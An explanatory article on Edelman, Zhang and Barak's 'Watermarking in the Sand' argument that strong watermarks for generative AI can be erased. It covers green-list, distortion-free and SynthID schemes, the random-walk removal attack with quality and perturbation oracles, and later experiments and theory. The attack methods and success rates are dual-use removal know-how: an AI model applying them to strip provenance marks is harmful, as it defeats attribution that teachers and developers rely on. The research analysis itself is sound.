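# "Watermarking in the Sand": Barak, Edelman and Zhang on the impossibility of strong watermarks for generative AI

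## What the post claims and how a text watermark works

*Watermarking in the Sand* (2023) is a blog post in which the computer scientists Ben Edelman, Hanlin Zhang and Boaz Barak argue that no watermark in the output of a generative AI model can withstand a determined attacker. The attacker needs only a way to judge an output's quality and a way to make small random changes to it.

A watermark here is a statistical signal, too faint for a reader to notice, that a developer adds to a model's text or images so that a detector can later identify them as the model's. Teachers would like to use watermarks to spot machine-written essays, and developers would like to use them to keep machine text out of their training data. An alternative is a classifier that detects machine-like style. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*,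 point out that such classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others. Classifiers also depend on a gap between human and machine writing that may close as models improve, whereas a watermark still works without that gap because the developer adds the signal deliberately.

The post, published on the blog of Harvard's Kempner Institute, summarises a longer paper by Zhang, Edelman and Barak of Harvard, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese of George Mason University, and Daniele Venturi of Sapienza University of Rome. They released the paper as a preprint on 7 November 2023, two days before the post. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), the version for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna, narrowed the title from generative models to language models but still includes preliminary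 results on images. It opens with the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI", and the dispute is over the words "difficult to remove". Barak also gave a short talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* (2023), dated 9 December. The index of his own blog, *Windows on Theory*, shows no post on the paper.

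### Green lists and the z-score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score called a logit. A standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token at random according to them. Because of this random draw, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Text watermarks of this kind work by influencing the draw.

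Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that has become a common reference point. Before drawing each token, the program feeds the previous token into a hash function, whose output seeds a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", holding a share γ of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and draws as usual. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can later rebuild the lists from the text, without the model. To keep detection private, the developer makes the seed depend on a secret key as well.

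With δ = 2, each green token's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4 before the softmax converts the weights to probabilities. If two words each have a 50% chance and only one is green, the green one's chance rises to about 88%. The boost has little effect when the model is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" and is on the red list while every alternative is green, it still appears about 93% of the time.

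No single token proves anything, so the detector counts. Let T be the number of tokens and g the number of green ones. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about γT times, and the z-score measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A text with 144 green tokens is 44 above the expected count, so z ≈ 6.2, which would almost never happen by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' opening example uses γ = 0.25 and a passage of only 36 tokens. They expected 9 green tokens from a human writer and found 28. The probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

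In their tests with 200 tokens, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts at a threshold of z = 4. The misses were mainly low-entropy texts, where the model had only one plausible continuation for most tokens. Some of these were passages the model had memorised from human writing. Standard computer code has the same problem because it leaves few choices in which to hide a signal. Every scheme below shares this limit, and Barak, Edelman and Zhang rely on it later.

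### Marking without changing the odds

The green-list scheme may make the text worse, because δ changes the odds of each word. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and", the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3. A key that makes only "grey" green raises its probability to about 0.76, while a key that makes only "overcast" green raises that word's to about 0.95. Averaged over all the ways of colouring the two words, the probability of "overcast" is about 0.65 instead of 0.7, so the two effects do not cancel.

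Other schemes keep the model's probabilities and change only the source of the randomness. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, illustrate theirs with a vocabulary of two tokens. The developer and the detector share a secret key, which is a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each position in the text. In the weather sentence, the model would write "overcast" if the secret number is 0.7 or less and "grey" otherwise. A random number between 0 and 1 falls in that range 70% of the time, so the scheme is "distortion-free" in the sense that, on average over keys, "overcast" appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark.

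The words nevertheless carry a trace of the key. Wherever the model wrote "overcast" at those odds, the secret number averages 0.35, and wherever it wrote "grey", 0.85. If a person wrote the sentence without the key, the numbers would average 0.5 beside either word. The detector lines the text up against the secret sequence and tests for this link, without needing the prompt or the model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game whose players read their moves off the digits of pi, from a random starting point, instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi can tell from the record of moves where they came from.

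SynthID-Text, built by Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind (Claude now uses a version of it), achieves the same result by a different method. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them, with keyed random functions deciding each match. When every match has two competitors, the average over the random seed again equals the original distribution. The team tested the scheme on live traffic, comparing user feedback across nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, and found no drop in text quality.

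Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who devised an early scheme of this family at OpenAI in 2022, gives the intuition behind such results in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. He describes any output as one sample from a cloud of exponentially many possible texts, nearly all about equally good. Steering the choice among them doesn't make the text worse for the reader.

That answers the worry in principle, though "distortion-free" may promise less than it seems to. The guarantee can hold for a single token, for one whole response or for many responses together, and the stronger versions make detection harder or require more computation. Dathathri and colleagues chose the middle level, which leaves each response undistorted but somewhat reduces the variety between responses. Cryptographers have a stricter standard called "undetectability", under which no efficient test can tell the marked model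 from the unmarked one without the key, however many queries the tester makes. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), none of the schemes by Kirchenbauer, Aaronson and Kuditipudi meets this standard.

A watermark need not lower quality, but there is evidence that some do. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that schemes which hash the preceding tokens visibly skewed the answers to prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, cites studies from 2024 in which watermarks lowered performance on downstream tasks or made models worse at following instructions. The post's argument applies whether or not a watermark lowers quality, and it covers distortion-free schemes as much as green lists.

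### What counts as a secure watermark

Edelman and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as a pair of algorithms. One modifies the model to plant a signal, and the other checks an output for that signal. Detection is public if anyone can run it, and secret-key (the post calls this "private") if it requires a key that the developer holds. In Barak's talk, a professor sends a suspicious essay to the company's server, which checks it with the key and reports back. A secret key makes evading detection harder because the student cannot test a doctored essay before handing it in. An impossibility result that covers secret-key detection is therefore stronger, and Edelman and colleagues claim impossibility for both the public and secret-key cases.

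A detector can miss a marked output, which is a false negative, or flag an output that someone made without the key, which is a false positive. The false positive rate is a probability over the choice of key. Because the developer picks the key at random, the developer can bound this rate in advance without any assumption about how people write, which is the main statistical advantage of watermarks over style classifiers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that, in practice, a human text could collect too many green tokens if it keeps repeating a pair of words that happens to produce one, and they suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

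The detector's error rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold. The post's experiments use a 5% false positive rate, a common convention in statistics. In the 200-token example above, that means flagging any text with 112 or more green tokens. A university that ran this detector on 1,000 honest essays would accuse about 50 students of cheating. At the stricter threshold of z > 4, which takes 129 green tokens, the false positive rate falls to about 3 in 100,000. But the detector also misses more marked essays, and a cheat who starts with 144 green tokens has to lose only 16 of them to avoid detection, compared with 33 at the looser threshold.

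A definition of security has to specify which changes the watermark must survive, because a scheme can have low error rates on untouched text and still be insecure. For example, a line at the foot of every essay stating that an AI wrote it would be easy to detect, but anyone could delete it.

- A **weak** watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, for example edits to a limited share of the words in a text, or small changes to each pixel of an image. At the very least, the detector must catch outputs that someone has simply copied and pasted.
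- A **strong** watermark has to survive anything that a computationally bounded attacker (one without unlimited computing power) can do, short of a significant loss of quality.

Weak watermarks exist, and some are fairly robust. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a simple version of their scheme in which all 1,000 tokens of a text start out green. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way can turn at most 400 tokens red, because each change also reshuffles the list for the next token. That leaves 600 green, and z is still about 6.3. Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect their watermark in 35 tokens of text from two of their three test models, even after random edits had corrupted 40 to 50% of the tokens. Edelman and colleagues claim impossibility only for strong watermarks, and they grant that weak ones like these have uses, such as preventing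 accidental training on AI text.

It also concerns only the removal of watermarks. Forging a watermark to attribute a text to a model that didn't write it is a separate problem, which Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) address in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*.

### Equal quality instead of equal meaning

The definition of a strong watermark leaves open what "quality" refers to, and the post's most important move is to settle that. Earlier work had mostly compared the attacker's result with the marked original. In *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, a 2007 cryptography paper, Hopper, Molnar and Wagner require that nobody can find an unmarked object *similar* to the marked one. Their example is a hacker who tries to strip the mark from a studio's film. The requirement makes sense for films, since a pirate wants that particular film rather than another of equal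 merit.

A student who asks a chatbot for an essay, by contrast, does not care in Barak's example about the particular essay that comes back: "I just want to get an A." Any other essay that would earn the same grade will do, even if it makes different points in a different order. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure quality against the prompt. They assume a function Q that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a grade between 0 and 1. An attacker who starts from a marked response y succeeds by finding any response y′, even one with a different meaning, that the detector does not flag and for which Q(x, y′) is at least as high as Q(x, y).

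The scoring can be strict because the attacker can make the prompt as specific as they like. For example, a propagandist who needs an article to make a particular false claim can put that claim in the prompt, and an article that omits it will get a low score.

The change matters because most earlier attacks on text watermarks were paraphrases, which have to preserve the meaning. Zhang and colleagues report that paraphrasing had mixed success against the more robust schemes, since it often left stretches of the original wording intact or made the text worse. An attacker who may also change the content has far more options, because any good essay on the topic will do, and a detector with a low false positive rate must leave nearly all such essays unflagged.

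## The authors' case: why any strong watermark can be erased

The attacker in the proof repeatedly makes small random changes to the marked answer, keeping each change only if the result is still good enough, until the answer no longer depends on the one the model gave. This works only if the attacker can recognise a good answer and if small changes can lead far enough away from the original. Zhang and colleagues state both conditions as assumptions and argue that they usually hold.

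### Judging an answer

The quality oracle is any means of computing the score Q(x, y) for any answer y the attacker chooses. It only has to distinguish good answers from bad ones up to the quality level of the watermarked model. The theorem assumes exact scores, though one can relax the definition to let the final answer score slightly lower than the watermarked one.

The paper defends this assumption by arguing that checking an answer is easier than generating one. The attacker needs that gap because the result is only interesting if the attacker is weaker than the model. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sandcastles in the Storm* that a strong attacker could ignore the marked answer and write a fresh one.

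For some tasks the gap is well established. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is quick, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. In the experiments of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to check such routes accurately but still could not generate them. There is no comparably exact test for grading an essay. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap is even wider in creative work, because the writer has to search for something both good and new, while the judge does not have to search.

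There are also reasons to doubt that checking an answer is easier than generating one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, and can become easier than checking. A generator needs to find only one correct answer, but it may still be hard to tell exactly which answers are correct. This complicates the argument of Zhang and colleagues, whose other assumption requires a great many good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that checking may even be harder than generating for language models, because they learn to produce plausible text and rarely see drafts with critical comments. The next section examines how accurate language models are as graders in practice.

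The attacker can also ask the watermarked model itself to judge the quality of its output. In Barak's example, the student who got an essay from the chatbot then asks it to "please grade this essay". The company might want to watermark the grades as well, but Edelman and colleagues reply that a watermark needs an output that can vary a lot, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If the essay is clearly good, hiding a signal in the grade would mean giving a wrong one.

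### Changing an answer

The perturbation oracle takes a prompt and an answer and returns a slightly different answer, for example with a few words replaced or one patch of an image redrawn. Zhang and colleagues call it ε_pert-preserving if, for every prompt x and answer y, the new answer scores at least as high as y with probability at least ε_pert. This probability can be small. If only one change in 50 is acceptable, the attacker discards the other 49, and the attack takes longer.

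The harder requirement is that a sequence of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other. The argument for this is that a watermark also needs many good answers. Zhang and colleagues' slides contrast a request for suggestions on research, which has many good answers, with the question "Who is the president of US?" The false positive rate limits the share of good answers that a key can mark, so at a rate of 1% there must be at least 100 good answers for every key to mark at least one.

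The theorem therefore does not apply to a prompt with only one right answer, but this does not help the developer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a set of linear equations with one solution, which the model must state in a fixed format. The attacker cannot change the response without making it wrong, but the developer cannot change it to add a watermark either.

### The walk and its limit

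The proof treats the possible answers as points in a network, or graph. An arrow runs from y to y′ if the perturbation oracle can turn y into y′ in one step, and the arrow carries the probability of that change. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Score the marked answer and call the result q₀.
2. Ask the perturbation oracle for a changed version of the current answer.
3. Move to the new version if it scores at least q₀. Otherwise discard it and stay put.
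4. Continue for a number of steps chosen in advance and hand in the last answer.

The threshold stays at q₀, so small losses cannot add up. An answer's quality may rise and then fall again, but never below that of the original. In effect, the attacker takes a random walk on the part of the graph whose answers are at least as good as the marked one.

Two properties of this smaller graph determine whether the walk settles down. The graph is *irreducible* if a path of arrows leads from every answer to every other. (Zhang and colleagues describe this as a graph without leaf nodes, or dead ends, but that is too loose, because a graph made of two separate clusters can have no dead ends and still not be irreducible.) The graph is *aperiodic* if the lengths of its closed loops have no common divisor greater than 1. The graph of a knight's moves on a chessboard is not aperiodic, because the knight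 changes square colour with every move and so is always on its starting colour after an even number of moves. An irreducible graph is aperiodic if the oracle sometimes returns even one answer unchanged.

If both properties hold, a standard theorem guarantees that the probability of finding the walk at each answer converges to a fixed value, whatever the starting point. These values form the *stationary distribution*. They depend on the perturbation oracle and the quality scores, neither of which depends on the developer's key. The detector flags an answer chosen independently of the key with probability at most ε_pos, by the definition of the false positive rate. The probability of detection therefore falls from near 1 to about the false positive rate.

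The proof treats the threshold q₀ as independent of the key, but q₀ is the score of the marked answer, which the key helped to choose. This gap is harmless as long as the score reveals nothing about the key, which seems reasonable for ordinary schemes. A developer could exploit it by making the quality of the model's answers depend on the key, but the model would then give deliberately worse answers under some keys.

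As a toy example, suppose that a prompt has 1,000 good answers, 10 of them watermarked under the key, and that every change is as likely as its reverse. The stationary distribution is then uniform, meaning that in the long run the walk is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 answers. Suppose also that the mixing time is 200 steps and that half of all proposed changes pass the quality check. The attacker then needs an average of about 400 queries to the perturbation oracle to complete 200 steps, and 450 queries give about a 99% chance of completing at least that many. After 200 steps, the chance of holding a watermarked answer is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, plus whatever small error the definition of mixing time allows.

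### The theorem and its factor of one half

Theorem 2 in Zhang and colleagues' paper covers any watermarking scheme with a false positive rate of ε_pos and any ε_pert-preserving perturbation oracle. It also requires the graph of good answers to be irreducible and aperiodic for every prompt and for every quality threshold from a level q_min upwards. Let t_max be the longest mixing time among these graphs. Then a single attack, the same for every scheme, needs at most

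O(t_max / ε_pert)

queries to the perturbation oracle, where O(...) means "up to a constant factor", and it succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − ε_pos) / 2.

In one corollary, the attack succeeds with a probability of about 9/20 when the false positive rate is 1/10 and the oracle preserves quality half the time.

The 45% success rate includes a factor of one half because of how the theorem sets q_min. For each model and prompt, Zhang and colleagues take the median quality of the marked answers over all possible keys, and q_min is the lowest of these medians. Using all possible keys keeps the threshold from depending on the key the developer chose. A marked answer scores at least q_min at least half the time, and in those cases the walk converges as described. The theorem gives no guarantee for worse starting answers, so the proof counts them all as failures.

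The paper's appendix removes this limit by replacing the median with any percentile v, which changes the factor of one half to 1 − v/100. With v = 5 and a false positive rate of 1/10, the success probability rises to about 0.95 × 0.9, or 86%. As v shrinks, the probability approaches 1 − ε_pos, the most that an attacker without the key can count on. In exchange, the graph must also be irreducible and aperiodic at lower quality thresholds. This is probably a mild requirement, since lowering the threshold adds answers that can connect better ones. The requirement looks harder to meet at the highest thresholds, where the few near-perfect answers must also be connected to one another through small changes.

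### Convergence is not speed

Irreducibility and aperiodicity guarantee that the walk eventually converges, but convergence could take longer than any attacker can wait. The theorem expresses the computation the attack needs in terms of t_max but does not bound t_max. Zhang and colleagues call the attack efficient on the further assumption that the walk mixes quickly, and they do not calculate a mixing time for real text.

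They do quote a standard bound on the mixing time:

t ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) · log( 1/(π_min · ε_dist) ) )

Here π_min is the probability of the least likely answer in the stationary distribution, and ε_dist is the error the attacker will tolerate. The number g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of step probabilities, and it is close to 1 when the graph has bottlenecks.

The number of steps an attacker needs depends only on the logarithm of the number of good answers, so having a huge number of them is not the obstacle. Suppose a text has 200 places where either of two words would do, independently of the rest. It has 2^200 good versions, a number with 61 digits, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 139. An attacker who at each step picks a place at random and chooses one of its two words at random will have visited nearly all the places after about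 1,000 steps.

Bottlenecks are a far more serious problem. Suppose the earlier 1,000 good answers form 100 islands, each holding ten wordings of a different storyline, and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing to another island. The graph can still be irreducible and aperiodic. If the key marks one whole island, the false positive rate is 1%, as before. But after 200 steps the attacker is almost certainly still rewording the same marked story, and would need about a million steps on average to leave it.

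Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that real texts have islands like these, possibly with no path between them. If a prompt asks for a story, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers. To turn one into the other by small edits, an attacker would have to pass through blends of the two, many of which would be too muddled to pass a strict quality check. The attacker could tolerate brief dips in quality or take larger steps. Larger steps mix faster, but the quality check rejects more of them, which drives the number of queries back up. The attacker also can't compute g for a graph this large. Against a public detector, they can stop once it no longer flags the text, but against a secret-key detector they have to guess how many steps are enough.

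This exposes a gap in the defence of the second assumption. Edelman and colleagues treat a rich set of good answers as corresponding to a walk that mixes, but a very rich set can still be split into disconnected islands. A watermark needs only a rich set, because the model writes its answer from scratch, one token at a time, and can reach any island by passing through half-finished sentences that no grader would accept. The attacker, however, can move only between finished, acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that good answers the model would hardly ever write might disconnect the graph, and they propose weighting answers by their probability under the model. That deals with islands the model hardly ever reaches, but not with several islands that it reaches often.

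The objection is weaker for word-level schemes such as green lists, because wherever the model had enough choice of words to leave a signal, the attacker often has alternatives too. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, describe an extreme case in which a text has 2L tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. Changing at most L tokens can turn any marked text into any of at least half of all possible texts. A detector that still flagged all of these would also flag a random text at least half the time, which would make it useless. The attacker does not need to know which tokens matter, because redrawing every token at random changes about half of them and produces a text unrelated to the key. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) similarly finds that no watermark can be robust without frequent false positives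 once more than half of the bits that encode it are effectively random.

### Do stronger models favour the attacker?

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to benefit as models improve, and they support this with a thought experiment. It uses a hash function h, which turns any text into a seemingly random number, here between 1 and 2^256. Suppose a prompt has N good answers. The attacker asks for an answer y that satisfies the prompt and for which h(y) is below 2^256/N. Each good answer meets the extra condition with probability 1/N, so on average only one does. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would then have no freedom left to embed a watermark.

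The attacker does not know N but could search for it by repeated halving. Although one answer qualifies on average, for large N the chance that exactly one does is about 37%, and the chance that none does is about the same. The attacker would therefore add a random string, known as a salt, to the hash and try again with new salts. Zhang and colleagues stress that their attack does not work this way, and that the models of November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions.

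A model that can run code can easily evaluate a hash, but finding a text that meets the condition is hard. If the hash behaves like a random function, the best method is to write good answers and test each one, which takes about N attempts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that any verifier yields a generator in this way, and that the gap between the two is the computation the search requires. For the text with 200 free word choices, the search takes about 2^200 attempts. For comparison, in *The Token Games* (2026), where language models set puzzles for one another, one puzzle was to find the number that completes the first block of Bitcoin, which would take up to 2^32 hashes (about 4 billion) by brute force. The model that solved it recalled the published answer instead, but a new essay with a new salt has no published answer to recall.

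A weaker condition would not work either. Each bit added to the condition halves the number of admissible answers and doubles the expected number of attempts. The model could meet a 20-bit condition in about a million attempts, but a text with 200 bits of freedom would still have about 180 left for the watermark.

Zhang and colleagues allow the hash to be simple and non-cryptographic, which can reduce the computation needed. Suppose each bit of the hash records whether the number of second-choice words at certain places is odd or even. With 200 independent word choices, the condition becomes a system of about 200 linear equations, which a computer solves almost instantly. But then the attacker can see the free choices and hardly needs the model, since redrawing the words at random would remove the watermark just as well. In real prose, each word choice restricts the next, so the equations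 no longer describe which texts are good, and the model may again have to search. The experiment shows that extra conditions use up the freedom a watermark needs, but not that a stronger model could meet those conditions with a reasonable amount of computation.

Edelman and colleagues also support the claim about progress by arguing that better models make better graders and editors, and that models which handle images and sound extend both abilities beyond text. A stronger model, they argue, does not make a watermark easier to embed. Zhang and colleagues offer the underlying premise, that verification is simpler than generation, "without formal proof".

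The part about embedding is open to challenge because developers can use better models too. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) places the signal in the meaning of an output, which a second model represents as a list of numbers, and argues that such marks are far more robust to removal. Rewording the text is then not enough to erase the watermark. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipate this case. If a story's watermark lies in details such as the characters' names, the attacker may change them, because the new story only has to fit the prompt. This works for a whole plot only if small, acceptable edits can lead from one good story to another.

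## Do the assumptions hold? The experiments and later theory

### The 2023 experiment

Zhang and colleagues first ran their attack in 2023, on text from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. Given the first 20 tokens of a news article, the model generated the next 200 under one of three watermarking schemes. The perturbation oracle was T5-XL, a weaker language model that refilled short gaps in the text. The quality oracle combined a small reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer, with GPT-3.5 or a grammar corrector to catch errors the reward model missed.

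| Scheme | Mean z-score, before → after | Mean p-value, before → after | GPT-4 judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 6.236 → 1.628 | 0.002 → 0.187 | −0.0877 |
| Unigram, a green-list variant built to survive a limited number of edits | 8.210 → 1.456 | 5 in 100 billion → 0.208 | −0.0812 |
| Distortion-free (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | 3.540 → 0.745 | below 0.0002 → 0.312 | −0.0675 |

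All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. The last column comes from GPT-4, which took no part in the attack and compared each attacked text with its marked original in both orders. A strong preference for the attacked text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else as 0. A score of −0.0877 means GPT-4 strongly preferred the original about nine percentage points more often than it strongly preferred the attacked text.

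The green-list texts had a mean z-score of 6.236. A single text with that score would have a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion, but the mean p-value was 0.002 because a few weakly marked texts dominate that mean. We therefore can't calculate the mean p-value from the mean z-score, or tell from a mean z-score just under the threshold how many individual texts fell below it. Zhang and colleagues chose the length of the walk so that the average p-value would exceed 0.05, and they expected longer walks to do better.

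The evidence on quality is weaker. The judge scores cover only successful attacks, slight preferences count as zero, and the judge was a language model. During the walk, the z-score fell steadily while the judge's score stayed around zero, but the team measured this on only 12 prompts.

As a baseline, T5-XL wrote 40 articles on its own, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality oracle was crucial. But the attack also started from Llama's text, which the baseline lacked, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two advantages. It does show that the attacker's editing model was far weaker than its target. GPT-3.5, however, was more capable than Llama-2-7B.

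The team later attacked two image watermarks and describes the results as preliminary. The attacks raised the mean p-values from below 0.00002 to 0.059 and 0.206, with judge scores of −0.088 and −0.138. The model that redrew parts of the images was not much weaker than the watermarked models.

### "Sandcastles in the Storm"

The strongest experimental case against the post comes from Harel-Canada and colleagues, presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles averaging about 660 words. They tested the green list and two other schemes, SIR and Adaptive, which also take the meaning of the preceding text into account. They tried seven perturbation oracles, from single-word replacements to rewrites of the whole document, and ran each walk for 100 to 1,000 steps.

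The graph is too large for anyone to compute the walk's mixing time, so the team tested whether the walk's output still depended on its starting point. They took two answers to the same prompt and started a walk from one of them. They then showed a language model both answers and a text from the walk, and asked which answer the text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would do no better than chance.

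The models could almost always tell which of the two originals a rewritten text came from. Each of the 4,555 tests covered about ten texts from one walk, and a model passed only if it identified the origin of every one, with the originals shown in either order. Llama-3.1-70B failed 53 tests. GPT-4o passed all but four of these, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high passed the rest. The team then made the task harder, with 500 sentence rewrites per walk and very detailed prompts that made the two originals similar. Again, o3-mini-high passed every test that the other models had failed. In one case, GPT-4o misidentified the origin of an essay on space exploration after 108 rewrites, although a passage on NASA's Artemis programme and lunar helium-3 still showed which original it came from.

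This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, and Zhang and colleagues' claim that their attack is efficient assumes that the walks mix quickly.

The quality oracle did not do well either. Several team members compared 795 edited texts with their originals, without knowing which was which, and the team checked automated graders against these judgements. The best grader, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. (F1 combines the share of the texts a grader passes that are good with the share of good texts that it passes. The paper's abstract calls the figure accuracy.) GPT-4o was too expensive for long attacks, so the attacks relied on a reward model with an F1 score of 69.8%. The human reviewers judged about a third of the edited texts that this model passed to be worse than the originals.

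F1 is an odd measure here because the two errors affect the attacker very differently. Rejecting a good edit wastes a step, which the theorem allows for, while accepting a bad one damages the text. Plain Llama-3.1-70B, the watermarked model itself, was the best grader at avoiding the second error, and people agreed with 84.6% of its approvals. That somewhat supports the suggestion that a model can grade its own output, though a 15% error rate among approvals is still high over hundreds of steps. These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheap reasoning models might do better.

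A watermark counted as removed if its score fell to within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text. By that standard, the walks succeeded 26.1% of the time on average across 21 combinations of scheme and perturbation oracle. Walks using the oracle from the 2023 experiment removed 37%, 32% and 2% of the watermarks, depending on the scheme. Ten volunteers then reviewed up to 20 successes per combination and found about 40% of them at least as good as the original. Adjusted for these reviews, the average success rate was 10.5%.

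There are several reasons to be careful with that last number:

- An attacker would pick a good perturbation oracle, whereas the average includes some that never worked. Sentence rewriting succeeded 74.7% of the time against one scheme, and 48.6% after review, although that correction rests on just 20 texts. (The results table credits this to SIR, but the starting scores suggest that the labels for SIR and the green list are swapped.) Against Adaptive, the best rate after review was 18.1%.
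- A second, untouched answer from the same model would also lose some comparisons with the first. The 40% should therefore not be measured against 100%.
- The walk accepted texts whose reward score had dropped by as much as 0.46, where the theorem's attacker accepts no drop at all. The average score fell from 0.35 to 0.03, so some of the damage may come from this tolerance. A stricter rule would have made the walk slower.
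- Adaptive, the most robust scheme, had quality problems of its own. Its texts averaged 16 grammatical errors before any attack, against fewer than four in unmarked text from the same model, and one had over 250.

Even so, the success rate was half or less when human readers checked the results, much lower than one would expect from the 2023 table.

### A trace of the text is not a trace of the key

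The result on mixing refutes less than it seems to. In the same experiments, models could identify the origin of every attacked text, yet the attacks removed a quarter of the watermarks, and three quarters in the best case. The models recognised content, such as the helium-3 in the essay, whereas a green-list detector only counts green words. A walk can scramble the words long before it changes the argument. The attacker only needs the detector's result to stop depending on the key, and full mixing is sufficient for that but not necessary.

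*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) gives a separate example, using a watermark for models that send each token through a few specialised sub-networks. After another model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector caught only 34.9% of those from one source model and 57.0% from a second. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. Paraphrasing therefore removed much of the watermark while leaving the text easy to recognise.

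Such traces might help a developer who keeps a record of past outputs and can search it for the source of a suspicious text. That would be a different kind of detection, and much harder than Harel-Canada's test, because the developer would have to search billions of texts instead of choosing between two.

The argument has a second gap, because the random walk is just one possible attack. Showing that it is slow doesn't show that strong watermarks exist. In *RMCW* (2026), a new scheme detected 99.8% of unaltered watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, but only 8.3% after strong paraphrasing. Its detector would then rank a marked text above an unmarked one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and this was the best result of any scheme compared. *Vaporizer* (2026) also found recent schemes vulnerable to rewriting that keeps the meaning. Resistance varied widely, and one scheme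 failed against every attack.

These studies don't establish the post's claim either, because it requires removing the watermark with no significant loss of quality. *Vaporizer* reports a trade-off between removing the watermark and staying faithful to the text, although fidelity is a stricter requirement than equal quality.

Three of the original team (Francati, Venturi and Ateniese) returned to the subject with two other colleagues in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. Their review of earlier work doesn't discuss Harel-Canada's experiments, but they come close to conceding the point about speed by describing the 2023 theorem modestly. They say that the walk succeeds eventually and that the theorem gives no exact condition for when.

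### How much change a watermark can survive

*The Coding Limits* asks instead what share of a hidden code an attacker must corrupt before no detector can work. Suppose that the code consists of symbols from an alphabet of size q, and that the attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. By chance, a share 1/q of the symbols stay the same, so the attacker changes a share of about

1 − 1/q

As in the example of "Zero" and "One" tokens, no detector can flag the result without also flagging random text. A code made of bits has two symbols, so q is 2 and the limit is one half. The limit is exact, because the paper constructs codes that survive any lower rate of independent corruption.

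This proof needs neither a quality oracle nor a mixing assumption, but it also doesn't take quality into account. If the symbols are tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, the limit is 99.998% of the tokens, and a text with that many random tokens is gibberish. The result matters when an edit that looks harmless scrambles the hidden code. The team found such a case in a recent image watermark, where one routine edit flipped about half of the hidden bits and erased the mark but left the picture visually intact. They add that removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive edits that alter the content.

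*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) offers an explanation for the limited robustness of image watermarks of this general type, which are placed in the random noise that the model turns into a picture. The detector has to run the image generator backwards to find the mark, which magnifies small changes to the picture. A more robust signal would shift the images that the model tends to produce and so lower their quality. But current removal tools for images either leave detectable traces or harm the picture, according to *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026). Those traces could expose tampering, but they don't depend on a secret key, so a developer who relies on them loses the watermark's built-in bound on false positives.

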